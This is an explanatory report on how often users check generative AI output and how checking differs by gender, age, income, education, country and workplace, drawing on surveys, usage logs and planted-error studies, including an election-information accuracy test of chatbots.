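# Who Checks the Output of Generative AI, by Demographic Group and Occupation

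## What checking AI output means and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code from patterns it has learned in large amounts of existing data. Most people use it through a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A chatbot's answers can read smoothly even when the facts are wrong, so in everyday use the user has to find out which ones to trust. Only some users look things up before they act, and some of those still miss the mistake. Researchers have begun to ask whether these differences are related to gender, age, education, income, occupation or knowledge of AI.

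The vocabulary overlaps a good deal, and it is easiest to keep straight on a single case. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new county asks a chatbot for the last day to register to vote. The chatbot gives October 13. The real deadline is October 5. (This is an invented case, dates included.)

### The terms

The October 13 answer is a hallucination, meaning output that is false or invented but reads as fact. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle such errors, defines a hallucination as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy or evidence. This definition covers both a chatbot that made up the date and one that copied it from a page about the last election, and the voter misses the deadline in both cases.

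Checking, which researchers usually call verification, is any step she takes to find out whether the date is right before she relies on it. She could open the page the chatbot cites, look at the county's website or phone the election office. Catching the error, or detection, means finding out that October 13 is wrong. She can check and still miss the error. If she consults an old news story that also gives October 13, she becomes more confident in the wrong date. Blanchard and colleagues separate attempted from successful verification for this reason. They also put skepticism before both, meaning that the user recognises the answer might need checking. Many people presumably recognise this but are too busy to check.

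Studies define checking differently. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey-based paper on the extra work users do to make AI usable, counts as a verifier anyone who reports comparing AI output with any external source. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) has separate codes for students solving the problem themselves first, comparing answers with classmates, asking the AI to recheck its work, and checking only when an answer looks off. Someone who only asks the AI "are you sure?" would fit one of the student codes but would not count as a verifier in the survey.

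Reliance means acting on the AI's answer. If a chatbot tells a woman that an event is on October 13 when it is on October 5, and she puts the wrong date in her calendar, she has relied on the chatbot. This is also overreliance, which *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) defines as trusting or following AI advice in error. If the chatbot had given the right date, the same action would have been harmless and would not count as overreliance. A count of overreliance therefore depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as the user's behavior.

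Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, someone might see a library poster listing an October 5 deadline and decide the poster is out of date because a chatbot confidently gave a different date. The idea long predates chatbots, as does the related idea of automation complacency, in which people who monitor a reliable system check it less as it fails less often. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) traces that finding to human-factors papers from 1997 and 2010. If this finding also applies to chatbots, people will check better models less and be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

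AI literacy is knowledge of how AI works and fails, together with skill in using it. In the example, it would include knowing that registration rules differ between places and change between elections, so it is risky to trust a chatbot's answer about them without checking. AI literacy is hard to measure. Verí's *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) cites an earlier review that found 16 AI-literacy scales by mid-2024, 13 of which ask people to rate themselves. Verí then pooled three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. The correlation between the two was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies come from one research programme and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. Still, when a survey finds that "AI-literate" people check more,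 "AI-literate" will often mean that people think they know about AI, not that they have been shown to.

### How often the answers are wrong

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, as questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

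Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

The definition of an error matters about as much, so chatbots have no single error rate. Across all the election questions in that test, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and counting misleading claims as well raises the figure to 10.9%. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, scored six leading models on whether their answers were clear, complete and up to date. An answer that gives the right deadline but leaves out the identity document a voter must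 bring would pass a test of accuracy and fail a test of completeness.

### Four quantities, and the errors that get through

How many errors a group lets through depends on four quantities: how much the group uses AI, how often the output is wrong, how often the group checks it, and how often those checks catch the error. Evidence about one of these is easily mistaken for evidence about another. For example, a survey showing that men use chatbots more than women do would not by itself establish which group checks more, and a survey showing that graduates check more would not establish whether they catch any errors.

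The four combine in a short formula:

errors let through = answers used × error rate × (1 − share checked × share caught when checked)

The first two terms give the number of wrong answers that reach the group. The share checked times the share caught is the fraction of those answers that checking stops, and one minus that product is the fraction that gets past. The figures below are hypothetical, though the 5% error rate is close to the 5.1% in the election test.

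| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used in a month | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers, at a 5% error rate | 10 | 1 |
| Share of answers checked | 60% | 30% |
| Share of errors caught when checked | 50% | 50% |
| Errors let through | 7 | 0.85 |
| Errors let through per 100 answers | 3.5 | 4.25 |

Group A checks answers at twice the rate of Group B but lets through about eight times as many errors, because it uses ten times as many answers. The rate per 100 answers shows that A is more careful, but the total number of errors is the better measure of where the mistakes end up.

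If Group A checked every answer, it would still let 5 errors through, because its checks miss half the errors. To get down to Group B's 0.85, it would have to catch 91.5% of its errors, which is impossible at a catch rate of 50%. So a campaign that persuades heavy users to check more often, without improving their checks, can reduce the errors they let through by only a limited amount.

The formula assumes that users act on every answer unless a check turns up an error, but people also throw answers away on a hunch. It also assumes that checks are spread evenly over right and wrong answers, which may not be true. Suppose Group A still checks 60% of its answers overall. If its suspicions are good and the checks cover 90% of the wrong answers, 5.5 errors get through. If its suspicions are bad and the checks cover only 30% of the wrong answers, 8.5 get through. *Why and How People Check Generative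 AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who check only when something looks suspicious may skip the output whose errors are hardest to spot, such as a wrong date that looks plausible.

The error rate can also differ between groups because people use different services and ask about different things, in different languages. In the election test, 32% of the Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The error rate also depends on how people use the tool. Blanchard and colleagues review a randomised medical study with 1,298 participants in which three chatbots, now well out of date, identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. Members of the public using the same chatbots identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A model's benchmark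 score is therefore a poor guide to the error rate its users face.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

No common kind of study measures all four quantities. The evidence comes from records of failures, usage logs, experiments with planted errors, and people's own reports.

A record of failure is a documented case in which an error got past everyone who should have stopped it. The best-known collection is Damien Charlotin's public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, which held 1,434 cases worldwide on May 14, 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The cases document actual errors and their consequences, without relying on lawyers to report whether they checked. But the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't count AI-assisted filings that had no errors or errors that lawyers caught before filing. Such records also overrepresent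 work that someone else is likely to check. An opponent in court has a strong reason to look up the citations in a filing, whereas no reader of an internal memo has the same reason to check its figures.

Usage logs record what people did with a chatbot, sometimes over many thousands of conversations, and do not depend on people's memory or their wish to look diligent. But they miss what people do outside the chatbot, so a voter who reads its answer and then phones the election office leaves the same trace as one who just believes it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who take personal questions to chatbots, notes that usage data often leave it unclear whether the user followed the advice. Logged activity is also hard to interpret. A click on a cited source is at most an attempted check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents,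 participants described deliberately reducing their oversight when the stakes were low, as well as lapses they had not noticed at the time. The paper concludes that the amount of interaction is not in itself evidence of effective oversight.

In a planted-error experiment, researchers give participants AI output that contains known mistakes. This is the most direct way to measure whether people catch errors. It can also measure whether they check, but researchers often don't record that. Blanchard and colleagues classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. In the studies that don't examine verification, a reader has to guess from the final decision whether anyone checked.

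The experimental setting also tends to make people look more skeptical than they would be in everyday use, because the instructions tell participants to judge whether an answer is true, while a voter at home only wants to look up a date. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those pictures, even though they knew the proportion in advance. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Sorting cell images is too different from reading a chatbot's prose for the exact figure to carry over, but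 the direction of the effect probably does. This suggests that an experiment in which half the answers are wrong will overstate the share of errors the same people would catch if only 5% of answers were wrong.

Most comparisons between demographic groups come from self-report in surveys and interviews, because a questionnaire can collect the age, income, job and habits of thousands of people. The best-known weakness of self-report is social desirability bias, the tendency to report what sounds responsible, as checking does. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), a study of computing students, warns that the students may have overstated how much they checked. Self-reports can also understate checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), which asked scientists to describe one remembered episode of AI-assisted programming, notes that some may have exaggerated their diligence,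 while others, who wrote only a line or two, may have left out checks they had made.

People's statements about how much they use AI are also unreliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no one said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but as many as 54% did. Actual use exceeded stated use in all four task categories. If people understate the number of answers they get, the formula's total of errors will be too low by the same proportion.

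The last weakness is in who gets surveyed. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, which makes sense for studying how people check but leaves out people who don't use AI. In a representative sample of 1,503 Americans that Kelley and colleagues surveyed in May 2025, 37% did not use generative AI for work or personal tasks. Even in this broader sample, only 951 people answered the open-ended question about checking, and 890 of the answers were usable. The population of users also changes between surveys. Ipsos polls cited by Kelley and colleagues found that the share of Americans who say they never use AI fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% five months later.

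Leaving out non-users can distort a comparison between groups, because some people avoid AI out of distrust and so let no AI errors through. If the wariest members of one group avoid AI while the wariest members of another use it and check everything, a survey of users will make the first group look less careful than it is. Social desirability can also distort the comparison. If everyone exaggerated their checking by the same amount, the gap between groups would not change, but a nurse or an accountant whose employer requires checking has more reason to claim to check than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

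## What the public says about checking, by age, gender, education and income

In two American surveys in May 2025, researchers asked people whether they check what a chatbot gives them. About a quarter of respondents in one survey said they rarely or never do, while nearly everyone in the other said they do at least some of the time. One survey included only regular users, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The questions also differed greatly.

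### Two surveys from May 2025

Kelley and colleagues work at Google and at the Ad Council Research Institute, the research arm of a nonprofit that makes public-service advertising. They surveyed people online from May 8 to 14, in English and Spanish, with a sample that matched the US census on age, gender, race, region and household income. About as many people answered the open-ended question on checking as used generative AI, so the results are best read as describing users.

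The question was whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never check. The 75% includes 117 people (13%) who said they always check and 250 (28%) who wrote some version of "yes" without saying how often. A "yes" could come from someone who has checked one answer or someone who checks every answer, so the 75% is a fair estimate of how many users ever check, but it doesn't measure what share of answers they check.

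Warren and colleagues, four of whose six authors did the work at Meta and two at the University of Copenhagen, surveyed 1,000 adults from the opt-in panel of the polling company YouGov. To qualify, a person had to use at least one of nine AI systems once a month or more, and the researchers turned away 1,586 people who didn't. They gave respondents a list of seven steps and asked how often they took each one, from "never" to "always":

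- looking for more information online
- reviewing the sources the AI gives
- comparing answers from several chatbots
- seeing what others have said about the topic online
- discussing it with a friend, colleague or relative
- discussing it with someone who has expertise
- asking the AI for a confidence rating

By this measure, 94.7% verified answers some of the time. Only 39 people never did, and only 14 always did.

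The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the seven ratings. If "always" meant the top rating on every step, someone who opened every cited source but didn't always consult an expert wouldn't qualify. Anyone who had once mentioned an answer to a colleague could truthfully tick "rarely" for that step and so leave the "never" group. A long list of steps would therefore leave few people in either group, whatever their habits.

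The same survey asked people how far they agreed with statements about checking, on a scale from 1 to 5. "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41. A statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false averaged 3.12. On average, respondents slightly agreed with both statements, although the two describe opposite habits. Some people may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

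### Why people check, and how

The most common motive in the YouGov survey was wanting accurate information for oneself, which 58.5% chose. Another 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on, 39.8% wanted to test how accurate the AI was, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important or high-stakes. (People could choose several.)

In the open answers that Kelley and colleagues collected, people gave more specific reasons for checking. Some had seen the AI make a mistake before, including one who had received references that didn't exist. Others feared looking stupid to whoever read their work, or sending a client something wrong. One said their company's AI policy required checking. These last motives depend on having an audience or an employer, so a person's job may matter even if age and gender do not.

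People who didn't check often said they used AI only for unimportant things, such as entertainment. Others trusted it, some because they believed it had access to the entire internet. A few had checked at first but stopped as the answers kept turning out well, which looks like automation complacency. Some felt that checking defeated the purpose of using AI: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

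F-Secure, which sells online security products, asked 1,500 American and British consumers in April 2026 what keeps them from checking AI answers. In *AI chatbots* (2026), the most common reason was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said checking takes too long, and 15.4% said they don't know how. The company concludes that the main obstacles are structural and have little to do with motivation or effort. That seems right for the missing source, but doubtful for "good enough". People who skip checking because an answer looks good may well be saving effort, and "good enough" is a more comfortable reason to give a pollster than not wanting to make the effort.

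Most people who check AI output use a search engine. In the F-Secure poll, 76.8% searched online, 53.5% relied on their own knowledge, and one in five asked the same chatbot again. Asking the same chatbot is a weak check because it may repeat its error. Warren and colleagues found that looking online and reviewing the AI's sources were among the most common steps, while asking the AI for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the least common.

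When Kelley and colleagues asked an open question, only 25% of respondents said they compared results with other sources. The figure a year later was three times as high, but that survey gave respondents a list of options. People typing a short answer leave out things that a list would remind them of, so the difference doesn't show that three times as many people were comparing sources.

Some respondents also wanted help with checking. When Kelley and colleagues had people mark up sample notices with positive and negative highlighters, people responded well to reminders to check the results and poorly to general warnings that AI makes mistakes. Several asked how they were supposed to check. In the full sample, 70% already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

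### How the wording moves the answer

Clear Spark Digital, an online marketing firm, polled 2,127 American adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Its press release, *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), reported that 17.4% of AI users always verify the information and about 12% rarely or never do. This poll is one of four recent measurements of roughly the same habit, and their results differ widely.

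| Survey | Who ran it | How it measured checking | Most careful answer | Least careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues, May 2025 | Google and the Ad Council Research Institute | Open question, answers sorted afterwards | 13% always | 24% rarely or not at all |
| Warren and colleagues, May 2025 | University of Copenhagen and Meta | Seven steps, each rated never to always | 1.4% always | 3.9% never |
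| F-Secure, April 2026 | A security company | How often people check | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% rarely or never |
| Clear Spark Digital, April 2026 | A marketing firm | How often people verify | 17.4% always | About 12% rarely or never |

The two polls from April 2026 differ by a factor of three on the share who rarely or never check. Part of the gap may come from F-Secure's inclusion of British respondents, although it reports that the two countries were within a few points of each other. Part may come from the wording. F-Secure's chart presents the 35.5% as the share who rarely or never check chatbot answers, but its summary applies the same number to answers "that sound confident". If respondents had only confident-sounding answers in mind, the number doesn't measure how often they check in general.

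The F-Secure poll asked about lapses in two ways, and the results are hard to reconcile. When asked how often they check, 70.1% of users said only sometimes, rarely or never. On a list of risky behaviours, only 30.9% said they had relied on an answer without checking it. People who check only sometimes leave other answers unchecked, and it is unlikely that so many of them ignored all of those answers. A likelier explanation is that users find it easier to say they check only sometimes than to admit relying on an unchecked answer. In the same poll, 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, so many of them would have been admitting a failure of their own.

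News coverage can describe a survey result as checking when the survey measured something else. Yext, which sells a service for managing how brands appear online, paid for a poll of more than 1,000 American consumers, in which 11% trusted the first tool they used when searching. BetaNews' *Only 11 percent of US consumers trust their first search result* reported this as meaning that nearly nine out of ten people double-check or look further. But many people who distrust an answer use it without checking when little is at stake, as with a recipe. The poll also covered every kind of search, including ordinary search engines.

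Comparing two groups is useful only within a single survey, where everyone answered the same question. Figures for young people from one poll and old people from another could differ by 20 points only because the questions were worded differently.

### What the surveys leave out about groups

None of the four sources gives checking rates by demographic group, though all four surveys covered people of different ages and both sexes, and publishing the rates would have taken little work. Warren and colleagues asked for year of birth, gender, education, race and state, and Kelley and colleagues had household income as well, but both reported checking only for the whole sample. F-Secure gives the sex and age band of the participants it quotes, but splits checking rates only by how widely people use AI. The Clear Spark Digital press release says that the sample includes breakdowns by sex, age and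 education, but gives none for checking.

Kelley and colleagues reported that demographic details accounted for less than 4% of the variability in their statistical models, and left them out of the analysis for that reason. The models predicted whether a person highly trusts AI results and whether a person thinks AI often makes mistakes. The researchers did not model checking, so this figure does not show whether men and women, or rich and poor, check about equally.

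Even for trust, the 4% may understate how much demographic groups differ, because the models also included how excited and concerned people were about AI and how useful they thought it would be. These attitudes strongly predicted trust. People who thought AI would be very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of highly trusting it, compared with people who thought it would not be useful. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) If women are less excited about AI than men and trust it less as a result, a model that already includes excitement may attribute little of the difference in trust to gender, even though gender still helps to predict who trusts AI. So demographic groups may hardly differ in trust, or they may differ because their attitudes do.

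There is some evidence that women and men differ in their attitudes to AI. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. Among women, 33% expected AI to affect them negatively over the next 20 years and 17% positively. Among men, the figures were 27% and 29%. Kelley and colleagues cite a poll by Lean In, an organisation that campaigns for women at work, in which 22% of women and 17% of men questioned whether AI is accurate. If doubt leads people to check, women should check slightly more than men, but no survey here tests whether doubt has that effect.

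### Gender: similar use, different confidence

Checking rates by group are not available, so the best public data are on how much each group uses AI and how sure of themselves its members are. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, a gap of 3 points, down from 11 in 2024. Men are still more likely to use a chatbot daily (27%, compared with 20% of women).

In the same survey, men were also more confident in their ability to use a chatbot, with 22% extremely or very confident compared with 15% of women. These percentages are shares of all adults, so they reflect both how many people in each group use chatbots and how confident those users are. Dividing each percentage by the share of that group that uses chatbots gives a rough figure for users alone.

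| Group | Use chatbots | Highly confident, share of all adults | Highly confident, share of users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 22% | 44% |
| Women | 47% | 15% | 32% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 66% | about 30% | about 45% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 6% | about 26% |

The gender gap remains after the correction and widens slightly in percentage points. Its meaning for checking is unclear, because a person can be confident in using a chatbot from knowing how to phrase a request, attach a file or get a better second draft, and none of that shows whether she would notice a false date. Warren and colleagues asked how confident people are in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbot answers, which is more relevant to checking. About 45% were quite or extremely confident, but the researchers did not publish that figure by gender either.

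People who use AI more often seem to check it less. In the Clear Spark Digital poll, 14% of daily users always verified, compared with 17.4% of all users, which implies about 21% for people who use AI less than daily. By Pew's figures, roughly 54% of men who use chatbots use them every day, compared with 43% of women who use them. If men and women are otherwise alike, about 17% of male users and 18% of female users would always verify, a difference of less than one percentage point. So even if daily use makes people less careful, men's heavier use would hardly show up in a survey of who checks, though it would matter more for the number of errors that get through.

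### Age: two clues that point in opposite directions

Gottfried and colleagues found that chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those aged 65 and over. The share with high confidence falls faster, from about three in ten of the youngest group to 6% of the oldest. Most of that fivefold difference arises because few older people use chatbots. Among users, the difference is less than twofold, as the table shows.

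The closest evidence on checking is about AI summaries, the short answers that search engines show above their results. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), a chart from the same February survey, shows that 72% of adults under 30 read them, compared with 60% of all adults. Morning Consult (2025), a polling company, found that one in ten American adults look only at the AI summary and never scroll down to the results, where they could check it. Young people were among the most likely to do this.

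This is weak evidence that young people check less. Morning Consult gives no percentages for the groups in its key takeaways, and it notes that the groups most likely to stop at the summary are also among the biggest users of AI. If the shares are of all adults, a group with more summary readers will have more people who read nothing else, even if its readers are as careful as those in other groups. People also have little need to read further when their question is simple, such as how long to boil an egg.

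The other clue suggests that older people check less. In the Clear Spark Digital poll, 33% of adults aged 61 and over trusted AI search more than Google, compared with 23% of those aged 18 to 28. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey gave trust as their reason for not checking, so more trust among older users could mean less checking. Yet 59% of people who trusted AI more than Google still used Google to check the AI's answers.

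The older people in that poll were also unusual. Only 2.4% of its respondents had never used an AI tool to find information, whereas about half of the adults in Pew's survey, and more than three quarters of those over 65, did not use chatbots. A 70-year-old who takes paid surveys on Prolific and uses AI is therefore likely to be more comfortable with technology than most people of that age, and probably trusts it more. Among non-users of all ages, according to Gottfried and colleagues, concern about accuracy was one of the most common major reasons for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest. Surveys of AI users therefore largely miss the wariest older people.

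In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect society negatively, more than in any other age group, and they were also the most likely to use chatbots. Their pessimism does not show whether they check AI's answers either, since someone can expect AI to ruin the job market and still trust a chatbot's answer about train times.

### Income and education

Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 41% of lower-income adults. This income gap is much larger than the gap between men and women. Upper-income adults were also more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (59%, compared with 36% of lower-income adults).

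The only clue about checking itself again comes from Morning Consult, which found that high earners and employed people, like the young, were among the most likely to read only the AI summary. This finding has the same weakness as the one on age, since high earners use more AI. Employed people also tend to be short of time, and the poll does not separate the effect of income from that of employment or lack of time.

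Education is the least documented of the four characteristics. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, a nationally representative survey whose latest wave was in December 2025, found that people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to use AI assistants. This held in a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. People who felt able to identify AI-made content were also more likely to use them.

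About half of the tracker's respondents said they could tell when AI had made a news text, photo or video. This figure is a self-rating, and recognizing AI-made content is a different skill from catching errors. A reader may correctly guess that a machine wrote an article and still not know whether it is true.

Education could affect checking through what people already know. More than half of the users in the F-Secure poll checked answers against their own knowledge, which catches only the errors they know enough to notice. A history graduate has a good chance of noticing a wrong treaty date but may be no more likely than anyone else to notice a wrong dose of a medicine. If so, years of schooling would matter less than whether the question falls in a person's own field. None of these surveys can test this conjecture.

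### How widely people use AI

The largest difference in checking between groups of users is by how broadly they use AI, not by demographic group. F-Secure compared people who use AI for many kinds of task, who made up 64% of the sample, with those who use it only for certain kinds or for simple tasks. Among the broad users, 41.4% rarely or never checked, compared with 25.8% of the others.

The company offers two explanations and says it can't distinguish between them with its data. People who use AI for everything may stop judging each task separately and rely on a general feeling that the tool is fine. Or people who never checked much may have been more willing to use AI for other things because they did not notice when it failed. In either case, if young and old people, for example, differ in how widely they use AI, they could also differ in how much they check. In a survey that did not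 ask about breadth of use, this would look like an effect of age.

The poll's report also claims that people don't put more effort into checking when a task is more sensitive, but it publishes no checking rates by task to support this. The claim conflicts with what people say elsewhere, including the 38.9% who told Warren and colleagues that high stakes make them double-check. However, people may check important answers less often than they say.

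### Differences between countries

A large survey has published rates of checking AI output by country, but none has done so by age, gender, education or income. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 15,060 people in 15 countries in the winter of 2024–25. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* reports the share of people in each country who said they review AI output and the share who said they edit it. EY's *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025) gives each country a score out of 100 for how comfortable its people are with AI. The table combines these figures for eight of the countries.

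| Country | Review AI output | Edit AI output | Comfort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 42% | 19% | 86 |
| China | 40% | 32% | 88 |
| India | 40% | 32% | 88 |
| Brazil | 31% | 16% | 76 |
| Germany | 27% | 15% | 60 |
| United States | 24% | 14% | 58 |
| Sweden | 23% | 16% | 58 |
| France | 23% | 12% | 51 |
| All 15 countries | 31% | 19% | 68 |

The numbers don't support The Decoder's suggestion that Americans may review less because they find AI useful and accurate. The article cites the 74% of Americans who think AI applications understand their needs, but the worldwide figure is 73%, and a one-point difference can hardly explain a seven-point gap in reviewing. Across all 15 countries, people review more where they are more comfortable with AI (a correlation of 0.94, calculated from the published figures), which is the opposite of what we would expect if comfort made people careless.

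That doesn't mean comfort makes people careful. The Decoder describes the percentages as shares of respondents, and if those include people who don't use AI, a country with fewer users could have a lower percentage who review AI output even if its users are just as careful. The samples also differ. EY warns that its results for India, China, Brazil and Japan represent only people with internet access, who in India especially are likely to be better educated than the general population. Training might contribute too. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), a later survey of 23 markets, found that 36% of people in the markets where AI use was highest had received significant training or education about AI, compared with 15% where it was lowest. People in some countries may also be more likely to say yes to survey questions.

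The share of people who edit AI output is 14% in the United States and 32% in China and India, but these figures don't measure how many people check it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to their landlord may shorten it and leave in a law that doesn't exist, or may look up every law it cites, find them all correct and send it unchanged. National figures for editing and checking can differ too. Of the 15 countries, South Korea has the highest share of people who review AI output, but only an average share who edit it.

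## What employees and students say, by seniority, income, training and industry

The public surveys publish no checking rates by demographic group, but one large survey of employees comes close. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The team works at the University of Melbourne, which shared the cost with the consulting firm KPMG. About two thirds of the respondents (32,352) had jobs and answered questions about AI at work. Their answers are now almost two years old, and chatbots and people's habits have changed since.

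### What the 66% counts

The study's best-known finding about checking is that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. This figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never" when asked how often they had done so. 24% answered "rarely" and 42% answered "sometimes" or more often.

The researchers also asked how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. About 56% appear to do so most of the time or always, 40% rarely or sometimes, and 4% never. If 96% ever verify output and 66% have ever relied on it without evaluating it, at least 62% of employees who use AI must have done both.

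Some reports of the finding dropped the word "rarely". *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (Melbourne Business School, 2025), the university's press release, gives 66% as the share who rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reported that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI's results before using them at work, but in the study's own figures, most employees say they usually do.

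Fifty-six percent of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said this happened rarely. This is probably an undercount, since employees can only report mistakes that somebody found. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have underreported their lapses because of social desirability bias.

### Age, income and training

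To compare groups, the researchers used a broader measure they call inappropriate and complacent use. Relying on output without evaluating it is only one of the eleven behaviours it covers. Others include uploading company information to a public chatbot, hiding the use of AI from colleagues, and putting in less effort. One item asks whether respondents have seen or heard of other people using AI inappropriately, which isn't about their own conduct.

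A calculation from the published figures confirms that the overall score for all employees is the simple average of the eleven items. The group scores seem to be calculated the same way. If so, the 65% for employees under 35 is the average share of them who reported each behaviour at least rarely, not the share who fail to check.

| Group of employees | Complacent or inappropriate use, at least rarely |
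|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 65% |
| Aged 35 to 54 | about 53% |
| Aged 55 and over | about 41% |
| High income | 70% |
| Middle income | about 53% |
| Low income | about 47% |
| Has had AI training | 63% |
| No AI training | 46% |
| Managers | about 62% |
| Other occupations | about 54–55% |

People who use AI more often have more chances to misuse it, and the young, the well paid and the trained all use it more. The researchers therefore adjusted their statistical tests for how often each person uses AI at work, though the percentages in the table appear to be unadjusted. After the adjustment, younger employees, high earners and those with AI training were still more likely to report these behaviours. The researchers did not list managers among these groups, so managers' higher figure may come largely from heavier use, or the difference may have been too small to report.

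The remaining differences are fairly small. The researchers measured them with partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in people's scores associated with group membership after the adjustment. It was 0.04 for age and 0.03 for training. For income, they reported it only for breaking AI policies, where it was also 0.03. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The effect for frequency of use was between 0.05 and 0.12, so how often people use AI is more closely related to their lapses than their age or training is.

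An effect this small leaves a lot of overlap between groups. Based on the unadjusted figures, if we paired trained and untrained employees at random, only the trained one would report a typical behaviour on the list in 34% of pairs, and only the untrained one in 17%. In the other 49%, both or neither would report it.

Country may also explain some of the overlap between age, income and training. The study pooled employees from 47 countries, and the adjustment the researchers describe is for frequency of use, not country. In Nigeria, 71% of respondents had some AI training and the average age was 38, compared with 20% and 52 in Germany. Comparing trained with untrained employees therefore partly means comparing countries like Nigeria with countries like Germany.

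In Australia, 57% of employees admit to relying on AI output without evaluating it, as do 51% in New Zealand, compared with 66% across all countries surveyed, according to the country summaries from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). Only 24% of people in each of the two countries had AI training.

"High income" means that respondents placed their own household on steps 8 to 10 of a ladder from 1 (lowest income group) to 10 (highest). People who think well of their own position may also rate themselves highly on other questions.

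### Why trained employees report more lapses and more care

Trained employees reported more complacent use of AI than untrained employees, but more of them also reported engaging critically with it most of the time or always (53%, compared with 40% of the untrained). Critical engagement is the average of answers to five questions, which cover verifying output, evaluating it critically, considering the tool's limitations, reflecting on whether one is using AI appropriately, and thinking about the ethics of using its content.

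The simplest explanation is that one measure counts lapses and the other describes a habit. Suppose an analyst with AI training uses a chatbot 100 times a month and checks 80 of the answers. She checks "most of the time" but has still relied on 20 unchecked answers. A colleague without training who uses it four times a month and checks two of the answers is less careful, but has only two lapses to remember. The researchers' adjustment should remove some of this difference, but the top answer on their frequency scale was "multiple times a day", which groups someone who uses AI three times a day with someone who uses it fifty times.

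Trained employees can also commit or notice some of the eleven behaviours more easily. Employees can only break an AI policy if their employer has one, and trained employees more often work for organisations that support responsible AI use. Policy-breaking behaviours were most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). Trained employees may also be better at recognising when the AI made a mistake.

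Gillespie and colleagues suggest other explanations. These employees may have formed bad habits before their employers wrote any guidelines, they may trust AI too much, or they may feel that their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide how to use it. Either of the last two would mean that training has a real downside. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply. It would help most to know how many trained and untrained employees relied on output without evaluating it, but the combined score doesn't show this separately.

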